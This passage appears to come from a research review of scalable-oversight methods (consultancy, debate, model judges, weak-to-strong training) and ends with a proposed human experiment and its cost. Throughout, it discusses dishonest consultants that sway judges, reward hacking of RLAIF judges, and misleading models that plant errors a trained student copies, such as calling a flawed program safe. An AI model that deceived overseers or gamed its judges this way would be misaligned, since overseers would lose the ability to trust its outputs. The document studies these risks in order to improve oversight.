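These experiments bear on the premise that the strong model can't use the exchange to its own advantage. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the experts saw the judge's current probabilities as well as the questions, so a dishonest consultant knew whether the last argument had worked. A model that writes a single explanation has to do so without seeing the judge's questions or probabilities.

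Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had people in the UK either talk with a model that argued for a political position or read a 200-word message that a model had written for the same purpose. With GPT-4o, conversation changed people's views 41% more than the message did, and with GPT-4.5, 52% more. In the wider study, the techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

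These participants were not trying to catch the model in an error or a lie, and a change in political opinion isn't a mistake. The conversations also contained more material than a 200-word message. So the study shows that an exchange gives a model more influence than a short text does, but not that wary people accept more falsehoods in conversation. The consultancy results are closer to oversight because judges knew the consultant might be lying, but they still often believed it.

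Persuasion can also raise confidence without changing the verdict. Among the participants who discussed a debate with one another, average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1 during the discussion, while accuracy barely changed (63.0% to 62.2%). No AI model took part in these discussions, so some of the overconfidence after consultancy may come from talking a question over, whatever the other party intends.

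#### Opponents and independent evidence

One reply to the worry about persuasion is that a second model can supply the evidence the first leaves out. The results support this where the judge lacks information. In both of the older studies, human judges did about 10 points better with an opponent present. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, more persuasive debaters made debate more reliable.

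The opponent has to find the decisive evidence and use it well. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly, which gave the judge little reason to side with it. The developer also needs some assurance that the two copies will really oppose each other, since the judge would again hear only one side if they shared an error or an aim.

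The other remedy is evidence that the judge can trust independently. When Khan and colleagues removed the verified quotations, model judges became less accurate in both protocols, because the side defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. Judges did best when they saw only quotations, so the arguments evidently helped the wrong side more than they helped the judge. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer is right.

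Debate brought participants in the newer study to only 57.6% accuracy, compared with 88% for the people who judged debates about stories. One reason may be that participants in the newer study had no verified quotations and weren't allowed to look things up. The questions, judges and models also differed, so the gap doesn't measure how much quotations help. But it suggests that adding an opponent is not enough when the judge can't check what either side claims.

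Both remedies make human oversight safer without depending on the judge's questions. Someone can read a finished debate or check a quotation and record a label without ever addressing the model. So where fixed-label experiments understate what human oversight can do, the reason may be that they lack an opposing argument or a trustworthy source. Researchers could give a weak supervisor either one without any live exchange.

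### Language models in place of human judges

Model judges are cheap, and researchers often use them to predict how people would do, but the results so far suggest that they predict this badly. In the study by Khan and colleagues, consultancy raised people's accuracy from 60% without help to 78%, whereas model judges' accuracy rose from 48% to 54%. Asking questions during a debate made no difference to people's accuracy but lowered the models' accuracy. People who judged debates were underconfident, while the models were overconfident.

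People and models also seem to find different things persuasive. Claude 2.1 ranked well above GPT-3.5 at persuading model judges, but human judges did almost equally well whichever model was arguing.

The newer study found a similar divergence. The table shows how often model judges were right before and after reading debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, when the experimenters had given the judges no starting belief.

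| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. The small models were also sensitive to the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. A human judge this sensitive to order would be unreliable, but a researcher who looked only at the average might conclude that debate itself was misleading.

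Consultancy, where the judge asks questions, was no better for model judges. Claude Sonnet 4's first answers were 84.4% correct, but its accuracy fell significantly, to 76.6%, after it questioned the stronger Claude Opus 4.5.

Much of the difference between people and models may come from what they knew beforehand. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so an assigned consultant had more chances to talk them out of a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Carro and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by prompting models to hold a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft don't exist. Claude Sonnet 4, when given such a belief, went from 13.1% right to 8.1% after debates, whereas people who really held one went from 20.0% to 44.4%. Neither change is statistically reliable on its own. The prompt also told the model to answer from the assigned belief, so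 it may have seemed not to learn from the debate because it was following that instruction.

These results complicate the case against fixed-label experiments. Researchers can't fix the comparison just by letting the small model ask questions, because it may question and judge much worse than a person would, in which case its failures would be weak evidence about human overseers. Its successes would also need checking with people, since a judge that already knows most of the answers differs from an overseer who has to learn them from the model.

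## Training a strong model on labels obtained by questioning

When an overseer reaches better verdicts by questioning a strong model, the labels used to train the model improve, but the trained model may not improve as much. To measure how much of the improvement carries over, researchers have to train one student model on labels made with questioning and another on labels made without it.

### Background knowledge from the strong model

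*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (Sang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to train a strong model on labels obtained by questioning. The task was to judge whether a proposed answer to a science question was correct. The supervisor was a chat model with 1.8 billion parameters that had not been trained on the task. The student had 7 billion parameters, and an untrained copy of it helped the supervisor.

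1. The helper received the question, without the proposed answer, and wrote a short passage of background knowledge.
2. The supervisor read the passage and judged whether the proposed answer was correct.
3. The team trained the student on 5,000 of these judgments, half of them "yes" and half "no".

In a separate test, two copies of the helper argued for and against the proposed answer, and the supervisor read their final explanations.

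| Help for the supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 82.6% |
| Background knowledge | 74.9% | 84.8% |
| Background knowledge, 11 runs combined | 76.8% | 85.1% |
| Debate, one round | 64.2% | 81.9% |
| Debate, three rounds | 66.7% | 82.2% |

Passages of background knowledge raised the supervisor's accuracy by 7.3 points and the student's by 2.2, so about 30% of the gain carried over to the student. The passages can't have taught the student new facts, because they came from a copy of the same model. The better labels presumably trained the student to make better use of knowledge it already had.

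Debate didn't help. One proposed answer defined organic chemistry as the study of the chemistry of hydrogen. The supervisor rejected this when asked directly but accepted it after reading the debate. Sang and colleagues suspect that the supervisor was too small a model to handle the longer text, and that the untrained debaters followed their instructions poorly.

The successful version was much more restricted than free questioning. The helper got the same kind of request every time, and the supervisor could not follow up on vague or wrong passages. A textbook could have supplied the same help. The experiment is therefore evidence, from one dataset and one pair of models, that imported information can improve the trained model, but it doesn't test whether choosing the questions matters.

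### Debate as reading material for the supervisor

Lang, Huang and Li, who developed the selective method for weak labels, also brought debate into weak-to-strong training. Their paper *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) used a 7-billion-parameter supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter student.

1. Two untrained copies of the larger model debated each question in three turns: an argument, a reply that listed its flaws, and a rebuttal.
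2. The team added the transcript to the question and trained the supervisor on the combined text, using true answers.
3. They did this for four supervisors, each with a different set of debates on the same questions.
4. They averaged the four supervisors' predictions on new questions and trained the student on the averages.

The table gives the student's accuracy, with the performance gap recovered (PGR) in brackets. In the consultancy version, one copy of the larger model wrote a single argument for a randomly assigned answer.

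| Source of the labels | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supervisor, no debates | 91.5% (44.1%) | 88.0% (51.3%) | 88.2% (30.4%) |
| Consultancy | 91.5% (44.1%) | 87.8% (46.2%) | 88.3% (34.8%) |
| One supervisor with debates | 91.7% (50.0%) | 88.2% (56.4%) | 88.4% (39.1%) |
| Four supervisors, same debates | 91.8% (52.9%) | 88.3% (59.0%) | 88.4% (39.1%) |
| Four supervisors, different debates | 92.6% (76.5%) | 88.7% (69.2%) | 88.8% (56.5%) |
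| True answers | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.8% |

The full method also beat the confidence term that Burns and colleagues had used to improve their students. The confidence term reached a PGR of 41.2% on SciQ, 56.4% on BoolQ and 17.4% on CosmosQA.

The PGR figures make the gains look larger than they are. On SciQ, the supervisor scored 90.0% without debates, only 3.4 points below the ceiling, so an extra 1.1 points of accuracy raised PGR by 32 points. On a fourth dataset, of human preferences between chatbot replies, PGR doubled from 35% to 70%. But every model there scored between 48.8% and 50.8%, about the same as guessing, so the doubling is not evidence that debates helped.

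With a single supervisor, debates raised the student's accuracy by only 0.2 points on each of the three datasets in the table. Most of the gain came from averaging four supervisors that had read different debates. Lang and colleagues did not test four supervisors without debates, so averaging alone may explain part of that gain.

None of these supervisors asked questions. Even the consultancy version left out the judge's questions, so its weak results are little evidence about live consultancy. The supervisors also learned to read debates by training on true answers, which would not be available for questions that only a superhuman model can answer.

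### Two baselines for the same student

Lang and colleagues calculate PGR using the accuracy of a supervisor trained without debates as the baseline, and don't report how accurate the debate-trained supervisors were. The choice of baseline can reverse the apparent result. Suppose again that questioning raises an overseer's accuracy from 60% to 75% and that the strong model's ceiling is 90%, but that the student's accuracy now rises from 75% to 81%.

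- With static labels, PGR is (75 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60) = 50%.
- With questioning, measured from the improved overseer, it is (81 − 75) ÷ (90 − 75) = 40%.
- With questioning, measured from the unaided overseer, it is (81 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60) = 70%.

The 40% measures how far the student got beyond the labels it was given, so it is the right figure for studying generalization. By that measure, the student added less to the better labels than to the worse ones. The 70% is the share of the original gap that questioning and training closed together. For deciding whether to let overseers ask questions, the useful comparison is between that 70% and the 50% for static labels, or simply between 81% and 75%.

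Real experiments can produce the same reversal. Sang and colleagues do not report a ceiling, so nobody can calculate PGR from their results. But if the ceiling was above about 89%, adding background knowledge would have lowered PGR measured from the improved supervisor, even though the student got better.

### Judges and critics during training

Several studies from 2026 use reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) instead of a fixed set of labels. In RLAIF, one model judges another model's outputs throughout training, and its verdicts are used as rewards. The model being trained can then learn to produce outputs that the judge mistakenly approves, which researchers call reward hacking.

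*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested how much debate the judge needs. When the judge was deliberately weakened, adding a rebuttal after the opening argument and the reply raised the trained model's accuracy almost to the level it reached under the standard judge without the rebuttal. Preliminary tests with the standard judge found no advantage from adding the rebuttal. The results also suggest that how quickly the judge deteriorates during training may matter more than how accurate it is at any one moment. If so, an overseer's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how accurately the overseer will judge as the model adapts.

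*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests the idea that debate helps when the critic is more accurate than the judge would be alone. Changing the judge's size and instructions affected its performance with consultancy but hardly affected its performance with debate. Part of debate's original lead came from a setup in which consultancy did unusually badly. In the cleanest comparison, debate still led, by a smaller margin of 0.073 on a scale from 0 to 1.

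In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the weak model comments on the strong model's answers instead of providing labels. A copy of the strong model that can read the comments acts as the teacher, and the student learns to answer like this teacher without seeing the comments. The method somewhat resembles a conversation, because the weak model responds to what the strong model has just written. But the comments are meant to help the strong model use its own knowledge, whereas an overseer's questions are meant to improve the overseer's verdict.

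Improving static labels is an alternative to questioning. *Trust Functions* reports that a student trained only on the most trustworthy weak labels does nearly as well as one trained on true answers. The filter that selects these labels must be trained on a small set of known answers. On tasks where such a set exists and filtering works this well, questioning could improve the student only a little.

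### Which mistakes the student copies

The effect of training labels depends on what kind of mistakes they contain, as well as how many. Burns and colleagues showed this with simple classifiers trained on a language model's internal representation of science questions. The student classifier could use every feature in the representation, while the supervisor could use only some, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's judgments exactly. It copied them, mistakes included, and ended up hardly any better than the supervisor.

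The team then made labels of the same accuracy by changing true answers at random. Students trained on these were much more accurate than their labels, because random mistakes have no pattern to learn. When the team added random errors to a predictable supervisor's labels, the student filtered out the random errors but kept the predictable ones, recovering roughly that supervisor's original accuracy.

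Fine-tuned language models behaved similarly. At the same error rate, results varied widely depending on which questions the team mislabeled. Students quickly learned the error pattern when the wrong labels were all on the longest questions, but often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random. With ordinary weak labels, students often learned the task first and the supervisor's mistakes later. Stopping training at the best point would have raised PGR on the language tasks by about 15 percentage points, but finding that point requires the correct answers.

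Better labels can fail to produce a better student. When Sang and colleagues combined many copies of a small GPT-2 model, label accuracy rose from 66.1% to 68.9%, but the largest student's accuracy stayed at 68.2%. In another comparison, a student trained on labels that were 71.9% accurate reached 73.1%, while one trained on labels that were 71.4% accurate reached 73.8%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but neither comparison suggests that more accurate labels reliably produce a more accurate student.

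#### When the strong model causes the mistakes

An overseer working alone makes some careless mistakes and some that follow from false beliefs. An overseer who questions a strong model may correct both kinds but can also pick up false claims from the model. The model can probably predict these new mistakes, since it produced the arguments for them. Questioning could therefore make the labels more accurate overall and still leave more errors that the student can learn to copy. This is an inference from the experiments with artificial errors, and none of the studies described here tested it with real conversations.

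The hypothetical figures below assume that a student copies every predictable error in its training labels and none of the scattered ones. The cases with predictable errors include the 10% that the student gets wrong even when trained on true labels.

| Overseer and method | Labels right | Scattered errors | Predictable errors | Student right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer with many false beliefs, static labels | 60% | 15% | 25% | 75% |
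| Same overseer, questioning an honest model | 75% | 6% | 19% | 81% |
| Careless overseer, static labels | 60% | 25% | 15% | 85% |
| Same overseer, questioning a misleading model | 75% | 5% | 20% | 80% |

Both overseers improve by 15 points, but the first overseer's student gains while the second's gets worse. The honest model corrects some of the first overseer's false beliefs. The misleading model mostly replaces the second overseer's careless errors with errors it has persuaded the overseer to make. The remaining errors may also be more dangerous, because they occur where the model has convinced the overseer of something false, such as that a program with a hidden flaw is safe.

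Kenton and colleagues observed something close to the first half of this process in open consultancy, where the judge was as convinced by the consultant's wrong answers as by its right ones. They warn that training on such verdicts could amplify the consultant's mistakes.

Kenton and colleagues' consultant chose correctly on 88% of the reading-comprehension questions. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of its answers regardless of whether they are right. The judge's verdicts are then correct 80.4% of the time (0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.1), which may be a large improvement on the judge's unaided accuracy. But the judge rejects right and wrong answers at the same rate, so the consultant can't learn from the rejections which answers to change. If the rejected answers were filtered out of the training data, 12% of the remaining labels would still be wrong. The risk is smaller in debate, where judges accepted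 fewer wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues didn't train any models on the verdicts, so the training step remains untested.

Theory supports the general point about which errors matter. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study simple students that can represent only certain patterns in the labels. For the main kind of student they consider,

student's error = error with perfect labels + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent

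The student filters out the rest. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, and their errors have the same mathematical spread in both. The student's error is 3 in one situation and 6 in the other, depending on whether the student can represent the largest component of the supervisors' error.

Li and Cai also prove that, in general, no amount of unlabelled data can reveal which supervisor is best for a student. Comparing supervisors' labels shows where they disagree, but doesn't reveal the errors they share. This is a serious problem for questioning, because many overseers who talk to the same model may all come away with the same false belief. A few reliable answers would help, and Li and Cai calculate how many a developer needs in various cases.

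Their results cover linear students with squared error, and all their experiments use synthetic data. In one constructed group of supervisors, the correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did. They leave open how often accuracy and value to the student diverge in practice.

Another reason to expect diminishing returns is that an overseer who takes more and more information from the strong model has less to offer that the model doesn't already know. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* attributes part of the weak-to-strong gain to knowledge that the supervisor has and the student model lacks. On some tasks, training on weak labels lowered the student model's accuracy. In the experiment with paediatrics questions, the students acting as overseers contributed knowledge of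 their own, and questions from such overseers would probably help training most.

### How capable a supervisor has to be

One defence of fixed-label experiments is that their supervisors couldn't have asked useful questions. A model at the level of GPT-2 can learn to classify sentences, but it can't follow an argument or notice that an explanation is evasive. Lang and colleagues left out GPT-2 supervisors for this reason. The weakest judge that Kenton and colleagues tested, with 7 billion parameters, gained nothing from debate.

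Researchers who study generalization also have a good reason to use very weak supervisors, because they want a capability gap as large as the one that may eventually separate people from superhuman models. The models that Burns and colleagues used spanned seven orders of magnitude in training compute. Research on questioning needs a smaller gap, because the supervisor must be able to hold a conversation, and in 2023 most models in that range could not. Leaving out interaction was therefore a sensible choice at the time.

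This defence explains why the experiments left questioning out, but it doesn't explain why their results should carry over to people. A human overseer could still hold a conversation with a superhuman model despite the large gap between them. Small models that lack both the knowledge and the ability to converse can't represent such an overseer.

Researchers can imitate the gap between a strong model and its overseer by withholding information from the overseer. A capable model that hasn't read a story can ask intelligent questions about it, just as the human judges did. Kenton and colleagues point out that this gap is artificial, because a superhuman model would also reason better than its overseer. Researchers could create a gap in both knowledge and reasoning by using a small model that can still hold a conversation as the supervisor, on problems that require both. Lang and colleagues took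 a step in this direction, but their student was only twice the size of the supervisor.

### An experiment to measure the missing oversight power

A direct test would use human participants and train a model on their judgments. It would need hard questions whose correct answers are known but hidden from the participants. Each participant would judge the strong model's answers under four conditions, with six minutes for each case, about as long as participants took in the GPT-3.5 study by Recchia and colleagues.

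| Condition | What the overseer receives |
|---|---|
| Static labels | The question and the model's answer |
| Written explanation | The same, with the model's best explanation |
| Scripted questioning | The same, with the model's replies to a fixed list of questions |
| Free questioning | The same, with a live conversation |

With 2,000 cases and 100 participants, each person could judge 80 cases, 20 under each condition, in eight hours. Four different people would judge each case, one under each condition. All four sets of labels would then come from the same people, cover the same cases and take the same time.

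The researchers would train a fresh copy of the strong model on each set of labels, and another on the true answers to establish the ceiling on accuracy. They would also measure the model's accuracy without any training. All the trained copies would answer the same new questions, without access to the explanations or conversations. The main result would be the accuracy of the model trained on labels from free questioning minus that of the model trained on static labels. A positive difference would measure the oversight power that static labelling leaves out.

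The other conditions would show where the difference comes from. If the written explanation produced as good a model as free questioning, overseers would need information from the model but no conversation. If scripted questioning matched free questioning but the written explanation did not, the benefit would come from questions that someone could prepare in advance. Free questioning would have to beat scripted questioning to show that overseers gain from basing each question on the last answer.

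To test for harmful errors, the researchers could make a second set of labels for each condition, with the same accuracy but randomly placed mistakes. If the model trained on the real labels did much worse than the one trained on the second set, it would have copied the overseers' mistakes. The researchers should also repeat the experiment with a model instructed to defend wrong answers, since questioning might help with an honest model but do harm with a deceptive one.

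The differences between the models may be small. If the models score around 83%, as in the experiment by Sang and colleagues, detecting a two-point difference with 80% probability takes about 5,500 test questions when the models' errors are independent. Using the same questions for every model should reduce that number. Test questions with known answers need no human judgments, so a large test set adds little work. The researchers would also have to repeat each training run several times, because results vary between runs.

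#### The cost of each label

At £20 an hour, six minutes of an overseer's time costs £2, so the 8,000 labels would cost £16,000 plus the cost of running the models. Allowing six minutes per label in every condition makes the comparison fair but overstates what static labels would cost in practice. If overseers need only one minute to read an answer and record a verdict, a static label costs about 33p. The £4,000 that buys 2,000 labels from free questioning would then buy 12,000 static ones.

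The experiment should therefore include one more model, trained on 12,000 static labels collected at that faster pace. A larger set helps the student filter out scattered mistakes, so static labels could produce the better model if the overseers' main problem is carelessness. Extra labels would not correct a false belief that the overseers share. Questioning is most likely to justify the extra time it takes where it corrects such beliefs, and comparing the models at equal overseer time would show whether it does so often enough.
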